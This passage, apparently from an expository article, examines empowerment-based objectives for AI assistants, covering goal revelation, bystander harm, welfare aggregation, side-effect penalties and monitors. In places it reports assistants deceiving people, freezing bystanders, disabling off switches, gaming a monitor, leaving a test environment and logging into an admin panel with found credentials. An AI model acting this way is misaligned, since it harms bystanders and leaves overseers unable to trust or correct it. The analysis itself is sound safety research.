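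floor B ≤ goal revelation ≤ information from actions to events ≤ empowerment

Starting from the right, empowerment is the most information the person's actions could transmit, so what they do transmit can't exceed it. A person's goal affects the world only through their actions, so events can't reveal more about the goal than the actions transmit. The floor B comes from goal-attainment power. If people usually get what they want, an observer can guess that this person wanted whatever they got. With N equally likely goals, no two of which can come true together, this guess is right with probability at least 2^I/N. Fano's inequality converts this probability into a minimum number of bits.

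High goal-attainment power therefore guarantees some revelation and some empowerment, but the reverse isn't true. The hall with the switches shows that a person can have great empowerment while events reveal nothing about their goal. The paper uses a scrambled interface, which one can picture as a drinks machine, to show that events can reveal a goal the person never reaches.

The machine has a button for tea and a button for coffee. It works nine times in ten, and otherwise shows the same error message whichever button the customer pressed. If customers are equally likely to want either drink, a drink reveals the goal completely and an error reveals nothing, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits. Each customer has a 90% chance of getting what they want, and the floor is 0.53 bits. If somebody crosses the wires, customers who want tea get coffee and vice versa. An observer who knows about the wiring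 still learns 0.9 bits about what each customer wanted, but no customer gets it, and the floor falls to 0.

Empowerment is also 0.9 bits before and after the change. An assistant that maximized either quantity would have no reason to uncross the wires. However, the example assumes customers never change what they press. Real customers would learn to press the other button after getting the wrong drink once or twice, so the problem is most serious for decisions people make only once, such as signing a contract they have misread.

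*Goal Revelation* also tests how often the measures disagree in situations that weren't designed to separate them. It compares 50 states in each of 1,000 simulated environments. Each state has eight actions and five possible outcomes, with random probabilities, and each outcome is a possible goal. The theorem's ordering held in all 50,000 states. Average empowerment was 0.585 bits, average goal revelation 0.497 and the average floor 0.274.

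Empowerment and goal revelation picked the same best state in 57.8% of environments. Goal revelation and the floor, which rises with goal-attainment power, agreed in 41.8%. Two unrelated measures would pick the same one of 50 states only 2% of the time, so the paper understates the agreement when it compares this to a coin flip and calls the measures far from interchangeable. When the measures disagreed, they were usually close. The state with the highest goal revelation was on average at the 98th percentile for empowerment.

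The paper notes, however, that the simulation favours empowerment. Every outcome was something a person might want, and no one had crossed any wires. Agreement also fell as the researchers added actions and outcomes, and real life has far more of both. So empowerment may be an adequate substitute in small tasks where most effects matter to people, but a poor one where most effects don't.

### Choosing the goals

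Unlike empowerment, goal-attainment power requires someone to write a list of possible goals, and the way they write it can decide the result. The chief executive with constant nerve pain is a good test. Suppose that she can reach 1,000 other goals for certain, and a doctor permanently cures her pain. Here are three lists the designers might use:

| Goals on the list | Reachable before the cure | Reachable after the cure | Gain from the cure |
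|---|---|---|---|
| The 1,000 goals, and "be free of pain" as one more | 1,000 | 1,001 | 0.001 bits |
| Each of the 1,000 goals in two versions, with pain and without | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 bits |
| The 1,000 goals without pain, and "be in pain" as a single goal | 1 | 1,000 | 10 bits |

With the second list, the formula gives the same answer as empowerment, including the extra bit for a button that switches the pain on and off. The third list leads to a much more sensible answer, but only because its author already believed that pain spoils everything else. The formula treats all listed goals alike, so anyone who wants a goal to count for more has to split it into many versions. It also scores a choice between nursing and teaching the same as a choice of which hand to lose, if all four outcomes are on the list.

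Heitzig and Potham warn that "convenient" sets of goals could lead to wishful thinking, and *Goal Revelation* notes that an assistant rewarded for this kind of power could game the choice of goals. One of Heitzig and Potham's alternatives removes the choice by making every possible state of the world a goal. But then every pattern of the switches in the hall is also a goal. Over three steps, with no discounting and nothing further to do inside a room, the switches score 9.2 bits and the doors score 4, so the assistant locks the doors again.

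The measure could also weight each goal by how likely the person is to have it, and the assistant could update the weights as it learns more. This would bring the measure closer to what people care about, but the assistant would again have to guess their goals. A wrong guess could leave somebody stuck, as when Du and colleagues' goal-guessing assistant put a block on top of the real goal.

The model of the person matters as much as the list. In the menu example, the best number of options is 6 if β is 2 and 54 if β is 4. If an assistant raised its estimate of β from 3 to 4, its estimate of the power of a person with 19 options would rise by one bit, even though it had done nothing for them. Accuracy also isn't the only consideration in choosing the model. Heitzig and Potham (2025) assume that people expect the assistant to do the worst thing it hasn't promised not to do. They say they chose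 this assumption because it gives the assistant a reason to make promises, not because it is realistic.

They also let β vary with a person's circumstances, so the assistant has a reason to move people into states where they choose more reliably. It could let them sleep before a big decision, but it could equally give them stimulants if these improved their choices and did no damage that the model recorded.

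### Soft maximization and its side effects

Because the measure will leave some things out, Heitzig and Potham don't want an assistant to maximize it fully. Whatever the formula omits could otherwise end up in a terrible state for the sake of a tiny gain in power. They also want the assistant to explore, so that it can improve its model of the world. The assistant therefore chooses among actions at random, with probabilities that favour the better ones:

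probability of action a ∝ 2^(β_r × Q(a))

Here Q(a) is the long-term power, in bits, that the assistant expects after action a, and β_r determines how strongly it favours actions with higher Q(a). The grid-world experiment used β_r = 5. At that value, an assistant choosing between two actions picks the one with the higher Q(a) 59% of the time if they differ by 0.1 bits, and 97% of the time if they differ by 1 bit.

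This makes the assistant less sensitive to small errors in its scores, but does little to protect against large ones. At β_r = 5, if a mistake in the model makes a harmful action look 10 bits better than the alternative, the odds in favour of that action are 2⁵⁰ to 1, or about a thousand trillion to one. Lowering β_r would help, but the assistant would then more often choose actions that it correctly expects to disempower people. It already chooses an action that is 1 bit worse than the alternative about 3% of the time.

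Heitzig and Potham name other side effects that soft maximization doesn't prevent, including deception. Suppose two farmers would each repair their half of a shared dam if they expected the other to do so, and each wrongly believes the other is reliable. Correcting them would leave the dam broken and both farmers less able to do what they want, so the assistant has a reason to keep quiet, or even to create such beliefs. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalizing the assistant for any gap between what people believe about one another and what its own model predicts. The penalty would discourage deception about other people, but not about anything else.

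The assistant may also gain power faster than the people it helps. If it does scientific research and shares all its findings, some may be useful only to an AI because no human can understand them. Heitzig and Potham think it debatable whether this is a problem as long as people's power is growing too. It would become a problem if the assistant's goals later changed, or if its estimate of people's power were too high, because by then people might be unable to stop it.

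## Handling several people

Most of the assistants described so far help one person and affect nobody else, but in practice there are usually other people around. For example, a manager's scheduling assistant might keep booking the office's few meeting rooms at the best times, which gives the manager more freedom and everyone else less.

People also get in each other's way without an assistant. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, treat each agent's actions as a signal to its own future and everybody else's actions as noise. With a single quantity to control, their formula comes to

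empowerment = ½ log₂ [1 + signal ÷ (background noise + interference)]

Suppose a woman steers a canoe with a signal of 15 and background noise of 1, which gives her 2 bits of influence. If a second paddler adds interference of 4, she has 1 bit, and if he adds 14 instead, she has half a bit. An assistant that made him a stronger paddler would therefore reduce her influence.

Shah and colleagues simulated agents that each tried to raise their own empowerment. Two agents joined by a tendon cooperated when they were similarly strong, but when one was stronger, it dominated the other. An assistant that strengthens only its user could plausibly turn cooperation between the user and another person into domination by the user.

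### Bystander disempowerment

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, define the harm to a bystander by comparing two assistants in the same surroundings. One has learned to help the user, and the other, the reference, acts at random. For each assistant, they add up the bystander's effective empowerment E over time, with a discount factor γ:

J = average of Σ γᵗ Eₜ

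bystander disempowerment = J with the reference assistant − J with the trained assistant

A positive result means that the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander, whether or not it was designed to account for them. This can happen even if the bystander still gets to the same places. For example, if an assistant opens and shuts someone's door on a timetable, they can go out every day, but they no longer decide when.

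Yang and colleagues also prove a condition under which disempowerment must occur. Call an action a trade-off if it raises the user's present and future empowerment and lowers the bystander's by at least d bits. Let n be how many more trade-offs the trained assistant makes than the reference would (with later ones discounted), and let g be the most the bystander could gain from all other differences between the two assistants. The bystander must lose if

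n × d > g

For example, if 10 extra trade-offs each take away 0.3 bits, the bystander loses 3 bits. If everything else adds at most 2 bits, the bystander ends up at least 1 bit worse off.

Since g covers everything else, the theorem amounts to little more than the statement that people lose when their losses exceed their gains. It doesn't help predict disempowerment, which Yang and colleagues acknowledge is difficult to do. It does show that the surroundings alone don't determine whether people are disempowered, because an assistant that could block a doorway harms nobody unless it does so.

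### A test on 400 small grids

To see how often this happens, Yang and colleagues generated 400 random grids of 5 × 5 cells, with walls and movable boxes. A simulated user and bystander each walk to a goal by the shortest route, and whenever one of them reaches it, a new goal appears elsewhere. The researchers trained one assistant to raise the user's empowerment three steps ahead and another to help the user reach their inferred goal. They gave the assistants four different sets of abilities and tested each set on 100 grids. The table shows how often the bystander was worse off than with the random assistant, with standard errors:

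| What the assistant can do | Raises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% ± 5.0 | 49% ± 5.0 |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% ± 5.0 | 61% ± 4.9 |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% ± 4.6 | 58% ± 4.9 |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% ± 4.4 | 96% ± 2.0 |

The difference between the two assistants could easily be chance in the first two rows, but it is much too large to be chance in the last two, where the goal-inferring assistant did worse. Giving an assistant more abilities didn't always make it more harmful. The empowering assistant disempowered the bystander less often once it could move any box, perhaps because it had more ways to help the user without getting in the bystander's way.

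The middling percentages are hard to interpret. Any loss counts under the definition, however small, so an assistant that was equally likely to help or harm bystanders would score about 50%. The 96% is clearly too high to arise this way. The grids are also atypical, because the program that generated them put boxes next to the user to give the assistant something to help with.

Yang and colleagues then looked at the grids where the bystander lost most, and found a different mechanism for each set of abilities:

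1. The assistant that could only push boxes pushed them towards the bystander's goal. It couldn't pull them back, and it stood on the goal for the rest of the run. Only the empowering version did this.
2. The assistant that could also pull boxes arranged them to leave a narrow gap and stood in it until the user came that way. This didn't happen in every training run.
3. In one grid the bystander started in a corner, shut in by a box. The assistant that could move any box left it there, because the user's goal never appeared in that corner. The goal-inferring version did more harm here, since the empowering version gave some weight to the corner as a place the user might go.
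4. The assistant that could freeze the bystander did so whenever the bystander tried to move near the user.

The third case counts as disempowerment only because the reference assistant moves boxes at random and sometimes frees the bystander by luck. If the reference assistant did nothing instead, the case would not count as disempowerment. The choice of reference assistant therefore determines whether failing to free a bystander counts as harming them.

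Yang and colleagues suggest an explanation for the gap between 27% and 96%. For the goal-inferring assistant, the bystander's movements are noise that interferes with the user's goal, and freezing the bystander removes that noise. The empowering assistant estimates the user's empowerment by assuming the bystander moves at random, so it already allows for the noise and has less reason to freeze anyone.

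If that is right, the good result depends on a crude estimate. Under Shah and colleagues' formula, freezing the bystander raises the user's empowerment because it removes interference. An empowering assistant that modelled this effect accurately might freeze people just as readily.

The empowerment estimate measures how much a person's next move would matter if everyone moved at random afterwards. It doesn't use the bystander's real behaviour because someone who always takes the shortest route is predictable, and so has almost no effective empowerment to lose.

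### Other people and real assistants

Assistants already in use affect other people mostly through information. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of assistants designed around one user and identifies 118 risks that arise when other people become involved. For 94 of these, the study that described the risk also gave evidence for it. In one case, a shared voice assistant could answer one user's question by repeating something sensitive that another user had told it. In another, two people ran the same application on a shared server, and its temporary storage didn't distinguish between them. These figures count published cases, so they don't measure how often such problems occur.

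A measure in bits would miss much of this. A man whose flatmate learns about his illness from their shared assistant can still do everything he could before. He may lose options if the news reaches his employer, but the assistant would have to foresee that. Sharma and colleagues leave the question of how people use AI to disempower each other to future research.

### Adding people's empowerment together

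One remedy is to reward the assistant for the bystander's empowerment as well as the user's. Yang and colleagues tried this on 110 other grids, in which people had to pick up a key before they could enter their goal. An assistant that raised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. An assistant that maximized the sum of both people's empowerment raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 grids and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander also reached more goals, but the user reached fewer.

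The user's loss may not be a fault, because part of the user's earlier gain came at the bystander's expense. A more serious problem is that maximizing a sum doesn't protect any individual. If one plan gives the user 8 bits and the bystander none, and another gives them 4 and 2, the first has the higher sum. The designers could give the bystander's bits more weight, but the weight would have to be above 2 to favour the second plan, and higher still if the first plan gave the user more. Yang and colleagues point out that there is no correct answer to look up. The assistant would also need to know what each bystander is able to do, which is unrealistic when there are many.

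They call their sum "joint empowerment". *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues, 2020) had already used this term for the channel capacity from everyone's combined actions to the next state of the world. This capacity can be lower than the sum, as with the hallway light that has a switch at each end, or higher, as when a lamp needs both switches up and both are down.

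The joint version counts what people can achieve together, which suits the teams of artificial agents that van der Heiden and colleagues were training. But it is no fairer than the sum, because ten independent switches provide 10 bits on either measure, whether ten people have one each or one person has them all.

### Favouring the least powerful

Heitzig and Potham combine people's goal-attainment power in a way that favours those who have least. If person h has I_h bits, aggregate power is

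P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ I_h)

The sum runs over everyone who counts, and ξ, which must be positive, sets how strongly the formula favours the least powerful. Like the measure for one person, the formula is derived from conditions. The result must not depend on who has which amount of power, and it must rise when bits move from a more powerful person to a less powerful one. Adding a person with unlimited power must leave it unchanged, because the formula is meant to measure disempowerment.

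Suppose an assistant can choose among three plans:

| Plan | User's bits | Bystander's bits | Simple sum | P with ξ = 1 | P with ξ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 | 8 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 6 | 1.68 | 5.98 |
| C | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 1.50 | 6.50 |

The simple sum is higher for plan A, which leaves the bystander with nothing. With ξ = 1 the assistant prefers plan B, and with ξ = 3 it accepts a further loss to the user to make the two equal. Heitzig and Potham also consider more ordinary trade-offs, between people who have many options. With ξ = 1, taking one option from a person can be offset by giving two to somebody with equally many, or five to somebody with twice as many. With ξ = 3, the person with twice as many would have to be given 17.

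The formula protects a person's last bit much more strongly. With ξ = 3, someone with 1 bit adds 2⁻³ = 1/8 to the sum, so eight such people add up to 1. If the assistant takes away one person's bit, that person alone adds 2⁰ = 1. The other seven still add something, however powerful they become, so the sum is now above 1 and P has fallen. In general, this protection holds against gains to as many as 2^ξ − 1 other people.

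With eight others, this protection fails. Nine people with 1 bit each give a total of 9/8. If one of them drops to 0 bits and the other eight rise to 2, the total is 1 + 8/64, which is also 9/8. Any further gain for the eight makes the trade worthwhile, so the assistant would leave one person with no choice in order to give each of the others slightly more than four options instead of two. Heitzig and Potham justify the bound by the idea of minimal individual rights, but a right is weak if gains this small for eight other people can outweigh it.

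The designers could raise ξ to protect one person's last bit against gains to eight billion others. This takes ξ = 33, but the formula's result then depends almost entirely on the least powerful people. Reducing one person from 1 bit to 0.97 would count as worse than forgoing unlimited power for eight billion people who have 2 bits each. No value of ξ both firmly protects everyone's last bit and allows sensible trade-offs above it.

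Some of the priorities are attractive. With ξ = 3, giving a tenth of a bit to a completely paralysed patient who has none counts for more than giving unlimited power to someone who has 1 bit. But the least powerful people aren't always the worst off. The chief executive with constant nerve pain would be among the last to get help, because she has more power than almost anyone.

The formula is also very sensitive to how the designers describe people's lives. Suppose Ann and Ben can do the same things, but the list of possible goals divides each of Ben's goals into 16 versions. Ben then appears to have 4 bits more than Ann. A simple sum would still count a one-bit gain equally for both, but with ξ = 3, the formula counts Ben's gain only 1/4,096 as much as Ann's.

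Heitzig and Potham expect their assistant to be reluctant to give anyone the means to harm others, since that would increase inequality. But they acknowledge that they haven't studied how people affect one another's power, and much of a person's power is influence over other people.

### The present against the future

An assistant also has to compare power now with power later. Heitzig and Potham treat moments much as they treat people. Leaving uncertainty aside, the assistant tries to minimize

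Σ γᵗ 2^(−η Pₜ)

where γ discounts later moments and η sets how strongly the assistant avoids periods of low power. A high η stops it from sacrificing one generation's freedom for the next, but it can also stop people from investing in themselves.

Suppose a woman has 3 bits of power every year. A demanding course would leave her with 1 bit for a year and 5 bits in every year after that. With ξ = 1 and γ = 0.9, the number of later years it takes to make up for the course depends on the rule:

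| Rule | Years needed |
|---|---|
| Add up the discounted bits | 2 |
| η = 1 | 6 |
| η = 2 | No number is enough |

If γ is 0.99 instead, the course produces a net gain after 18 years with η = 2. So the values of γ and η, which few people would think to dispute, determine whether the assistant encourages her to enrol or tries to stop her.

The order of the calculation matters too. Heitzig and Potham combine power across people at each moment, then across time. If two sisters share a car, and whoever has it that day has 4 bits of power while the other has none, the result is the same whether they take turns or one of them always has the car, because each day is equally unequal. The paper's appendix describes an alternative that first combines each person's power over a lifetime. With ξ = 3 and η = 1, this version strongly favours taking turns, as most people would. Heitzig and Potham chose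 to combine across people first mainly for practical reasons. For example, doing so gives a figure for each generation's power and makes it easier to train an assistant.

### Who counts, and whether more people are better

All of these formulas need a list of people. The designers have to decide which kinds of beings can be well or badly off, and what happens to the list when somebody is born or dies.

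If N people have I bits each, Heitzig and Potham's formula becomes

P = ξI − log₂ N

Adding a person therefore lowers the aggregate power P unless that person has unlimited power. With ξ = 3, P is −2.9 bits for eight billion people with 10 bits each, and −1.9 bits for four billion. Halving the population raises P as much as giving everybody another third of a bit. An assistant that maximized P would have a reason to discourage people from having children, even if the children would have excellent lives.

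The assistant would also favor deaths if the dead were removed from the list, because each death would then raise P. If the dead stay on the list with 0 bits, each death is a large and permanent loss, which seems much closer to the truth. But if the list also included people who might be born, with 0 bits until they exist, the assistant would have a strong reason to bring as many of them into existence as it could.

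A simple sum has a similar problem, because any new person with some power raises the total. Eight billion people with 10 bits each have 80 billion bits. A trillion people with a tenth of a bit each have 100 billion, though each has far less than the one bit needed to choose reliably between two outcomes. Derek Parfit called the corresponding result for welfare the repugnant conclusion. Taking the average avoids it, but then adding anyone with less power than average counts as making the world worse.

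Heitzig and Potham leave these questions open and note that other approaches to AI alignment face them too. The designers of an assistant that books meeting rooms can just list the people in the office, but for a system that plans decades ahead, a list of people now alive would give no weight to anyone born later.

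## Choosing between a target, a limit and a monitor

An assistant that maximizes a measure will exploit whatever the measure leaves out, such as the uselessness of some switches or the people missing from a list. Designers can reduce the incentive to do this by using the measure as a limit on the assistant while it pursues another goal, or as a monitor that only people read.

| Use | What it needs | How it fails |
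|---|---|---|
| Target | A formula that is still right at its maximum | The assistant finds a bad outcome with a high score |
| Limit | A baseline, and some way to comply | The assistant can't comply, or complies in a worthless way |
| Monitor | Honest data, and people who will act on it | People start optimizing the reading, or ignore it |

### Targets, and inferring what people want

Soft maximization reduces the optimization pressure on a target but doesn't remove it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues don't claim that empowerment, goal revelation or goal-attainment power is a safe objective by itself.

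The main alternative is to have the assistant work out what the person wants and pursue that. In an assistance game, a person and an assistant act in the same world and receive the same reward, but at first only the person knows what earns it. The assistant assigns a probability to each possible goal and updates it by Bayes' rule:

P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

Suppose a man with toy blocks is equally likely to want a tower or a wall. The assistant believes he would put the next block on top 80% of the time if he wanted a tower and 30% if he wanted a wall. If he puts it on top, the assistant's probability that he wants a tower rises from 50% to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.3), or 73%. As *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out, this update depends on the assistant's model of how the person behaves in general. If the assistant wrongly believed that he stacks blocks equally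 often whatever he is building, it would learn nothing from this move about which he wants.

An assistant of this kind has a reason to ask questions, and to help someone through a door even if they will never come back. It would also try to cure the chief executive's pain, because she wants to be rid of it. But it has the same problems as desire theories, so it would help Rawls's mathematician count blades of grass.

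*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) tested the approach in the building game Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible structures as goals. A simulated builder working alone took 245 actions and finished 90% of a house. With the assistant, it took 179 actions and the pair finished 93%. Human players also needed fewer actions with the assistant than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for a human expert and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate the expert. When a player removed a block from a wall that was too high, the assistant removed the other excess blocks.

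These results depended on a realistic model of the builder, which Laidlaw and colleagues made by combining planning with imitation of five people. The experimenters also knew which house each player was supposed to build. If the person's real goal is missing from the assistant's list of possible goals, the assistant may obstruct them, as happened on Du and colleagues' grid. Laidlaw and colleagues also tried a slightly different reward, which counted only the correct blocks the assistant placed itself. They warn that an assistant rewarded this way might stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks.

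Goal-attainment power with weighted goals would be a compromise between preserving many options and pursuing one inferred goal. Heitzig and Potham note that designers could choose a point between the two by setting how quickly the assistant updates the weights.

### Limits and their baselines

Once an assistant satisfies a limit, it has no reason to push the measure further. But if it is maximizing something else, it will satisfy the limit in whatever way interferes least with that goal. Suppose a scheduling system maximizes a factory's output and must leave every worker at least 3 bits of empowerment. Three working light switches provide 3 bits, so the system could install them and dictate everything else the workers do.

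Heitzig and Potham mention two possible limits: long-term human power must never decrease, or it must never fall below its starting level. They note that such a rule may be impossible to satisfy. For example, a man with a progressive illness may have 5 bits of power now and 4 next year even with the best care. If the designers tell the assistant to get as close to 5 as it can, the limit has become a target. A rule against any decrease is stricter, because every gain sets a new minimum. An assistant that found someone a month's temporary work would break the rule as the month ran out.

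A limit also needs a baseline, the situation with which the assistant compares the present one. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compared three baselines for robots that should avoid needless damage:

| Baseline | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The world when the robot started | The robot prevents changes that other people want. In a simulated restaurant, it took a sushi dish off a conveyor belt before a hungry customer could eat it. |
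| The world if the robot had never acted | The robot undoes its own good work. It earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt, then put the vase back to break as it would have done anyway. |
| The world if the robot had skipped only its latest action | The robot gets away with harm whenever doing nothing would be worse. If it is driving on a winding road, doing nothing means a crash, so it isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car. |

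The last baseline worked best in the tests, provided the robot compared how both situations would develop. Otherwise the robot would miss delayed effects, such as a vase that breaks two steps after the robot puts it on the belt.

Limits on human power also require a choice of baseline. If a care robot is halfway through lifting a man out of the bath and the baseline is letting go, almost anything it does will leave him with more power than the baseline would. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes another baseline, proposed by Kosoy, which is how well an agent would do if it always handed the decision to a human. This baseline suits an assistant that recommends investments better than a robot that is holding someone up.

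### Penalizing lost options

Krakovna and colleagues consider strict limits too inflexible as a general rule, because a robot that may never do anything irreversible can't break eggs to make an omelette. They subtract a penalty from the robot's reward instead:

total reward = task reward − β × d

Here β sets the strength of the penalty and d measures the damage. For relative reachability, their preferred measure, d is the average over all possible states s of

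max[R(baseline, s) − R(current, s), 0]

where R(x, s) is how easily the robot can get from x to s, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Suppose a robot can break any of ten vases but can't mend them. At first it can reach all 1,024 patterns of broken and intact vases. Breaking one puts half of these out of reach, so d is 0.5 if delays don't count. With β = 10, the robot loses 5 points, so it will take a detour that loses it 1 point to save a vase but will still break one for a task worth 50 points. Breaking all ten gives a d of 0.999, so the penalty is only about twice that for breaking one. A cruder measure, based only on whether the robot can restore the baseline, would give the same penalty for one vase as for ten.

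Empowerment would fall by 1 bit for each broken vase, which seems more sensible. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that a robot can destroy one option and add another without changing its empowerment. Similarly, a limit of 3 bits would allow an assistant to stop someone from visiting their eight friends and give them eight television channels instead. Relative reachability counts every lost state and doesn't offset the losses with new states.

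Attainable utility preservation replaces the states with a set of reward functions and penalizes changes in how well the agent could do on each. According to *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), this makes agents cautious even when the reward functions are random. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) found that a single random function was enough for an agent to avoid many side effects in large simulated worlds.

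Designers can penalize an agent only for losses of ability, or for both losses and gains. Krakovna and colleagues tested both options on agents that could disable their off switch, measuring changes in relative reachability or attainable utility against a world in which the agent had never acted. The agents disabled the switch when the penalty counted only losses, and left it alone when the penalty also counted gains. However, penalizing gains also discourages the agent from making improvements.

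These penalties protect the agent's options, which may differ from the person's. A robot that locks a woman out of her house and keeps the key can still go everywhere it could before. Designers could instead calculate what she can reach, but Yang and colleagues note that such measures miss some losses of influence, as in the example of the door that opens and shuts on a timetable. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly tested agents built on language models for side effects after training.

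### A monitor calculated from logs

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose a monitor called the satisfaction floor. Despite its name, it is not a limit on what an assistant may do, but a lower bound on goal revelation, which is how much an observer could learn from events about what a person wanted. The calculation has four steps:

1. Divide the logs into periods in which each person pursues one goal from a list of N.
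2. Find P, the share of periods in which people reached the goal they were pursuing.
3. Count how many goals on the list each outcome satisfied, intended or not. Divide the average by N to get q, the chance that an outcome satisfies a goal picked at random.
4. Calculate the floor: P log₂(P/q) + (1 − P) log₂[(1 − P)/(1 − q)].

Suppose a town council's assistant offers 20 services and the council examines 1,000 sessions, 50 for each service. In 700 of them, people got the service they came for. The sessions completed 2,000 services in all, because renewing a permit may also update an address, for example. The average session therefore completed 2 of the 20, so q is 0.1 and the floor is

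0.7 log₂(0.7/0.1) + 0.3 log₂(0.3/0.9) = 1.97 − 0.48 = 1.49 bits

Outcomes could reveal at most 4.32 bits about a choice among 20 services, and the result shows that they revealed at least 1.49. Since empowerment is never lower than goal revelation, people's empowerment during a session was also at least 1.49 bits. Random variation in the success rate could move the estimate by about 0.13 bits either way, so the council shouldn't worry about a fall of 0.05 bits.

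The floor doesn't certify that people got what they wanted. Here are some other assistants the council might have:

| Assistant | P | q | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores what people want and completes two services at random | 10% | 10% | 0 bits |
| Gives half of the people what they want | 50% | 10% | 0.74 bits |
| Never completes the service people want, but completes two others | 0% | 10% | 0.15 bits |
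| Never completes the service people want, but completes ten others | 0% | 50% | 1.00 bit |
| Succeeds 70% of the time and never does anything extra | 70% | 3.5% | 2.52 bits |

An assistant that thwarts every goal can score higher than one that succeeds half the time, because consistently avoiding what people want also reveals what they want. The council therefore has to check that P is greater than q before treating a high floor as a good sign.

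The last row shows what could happen if the council trained its assistant to raise the floor. The assistant could gain about as much by refusing to update addresses unless asked as by raising its success rate from 70% to 90%. It could also steer people towards easy services. If it recorded their goals itself, it could list whatever it had done as what they wanted. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that rewarding a system on its own measurement corrupts the measurement. Engineers who build 50 versions and release the one with the highest floor create the same pressure, even if they never use the floor in training.

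### Monitoring an AI agent's own influence

People may also want to monitor how much influence an AI system has. Song and colleagues use their contrastive estimate of effective empowerment for this, partly because tests with fixed goals can miss abilities that nobody thought to test. Their estimator receives no information about success.

On the grid and the Tower of Hanoi, agents with more effective empowerment generally earned more reward. Removing the instruction to reason step by step cut empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 on the Tower of Hanoi. The researchers also tested four models on realistic websites. On three kinds of site, the rank correlation between empowerment and reward was between 0.83 and 0.94. A shopping site showed no clear relation, but the difficulty there may have been reasoning about prices rather than navigating the site. When the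 researchers pooled all the sites, the correlation was only 0.39.

Customer-service tasks also gave mixed results. On airline tasks, three models of increasing size scored 0.59, 0.71 and 0.74 bits, in the same order as their rewards, though this would happen by chance one time in six. On retail tasks, where all three nearly always failed, the order reversed. The smaller models made up many kinds of invalid command, each with a different error message, and the estimator counted these messages as influence.

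One model, Qwen, had high empowerment on a copy of the discussion site Reddit but did its tasks badly. In 40% of its attempts, it left the test site for real websites. Song and colleagues rightly treat this as a case where empowerment failed to predict success, but a safety team would want to know about an agent that leaves its test environment.

Song and colleagues also tested whether the estimate rises when an agent gains access to more of a system. The agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and log in to a shop's administration panel, which it did in 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid login details scored 0.268 bits on average, compared with −0.094 for invalid ones (p < 0.001). True mutual information can't be negative, so these estimates are only approximate. A high score also doesn't show whether the agent was allowed to log in, so a person has to check. Song and colleagues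 recommend using the measure alongside task results and explicit safety checks, and warn that optimizing it could encourage agents to game it or explore unsafely.

### A procedure for choosing

1. If you can check whether people got what they wanted, use that as the target. Tests for a program or a plan for a house are better than a number of bits. If there are many possible goals and you have good data on how people pursue them, consider an assistance game.
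2. Before making bits a target, work out which outcome would score highest, including absurd ones. Go ahead only if the assistant has no way to produce a bad outcome with a high score. Ellis and colleagues' assistant, for example, can only choose where to stop writing.
3. If there are abilities that nobody should lose, such as leaving the house or switching off the assistant, protect each one by name, because a total in bits allows swaps. Choose a baseline, test whether the assistant can always comply, and decide in advance who takes over when it can't.
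4. If you are worried about damage that you can't list, penalize lost options, and calculate them for the people affected as well as for the assistant.
5. Monitor the result whichever of these you choose. Get people's goals from the people themselves, and report success rates next to the bits. Keep the readings out of training and out of the choice between versions, and give someone the authority to stop the assistant if they get worse.
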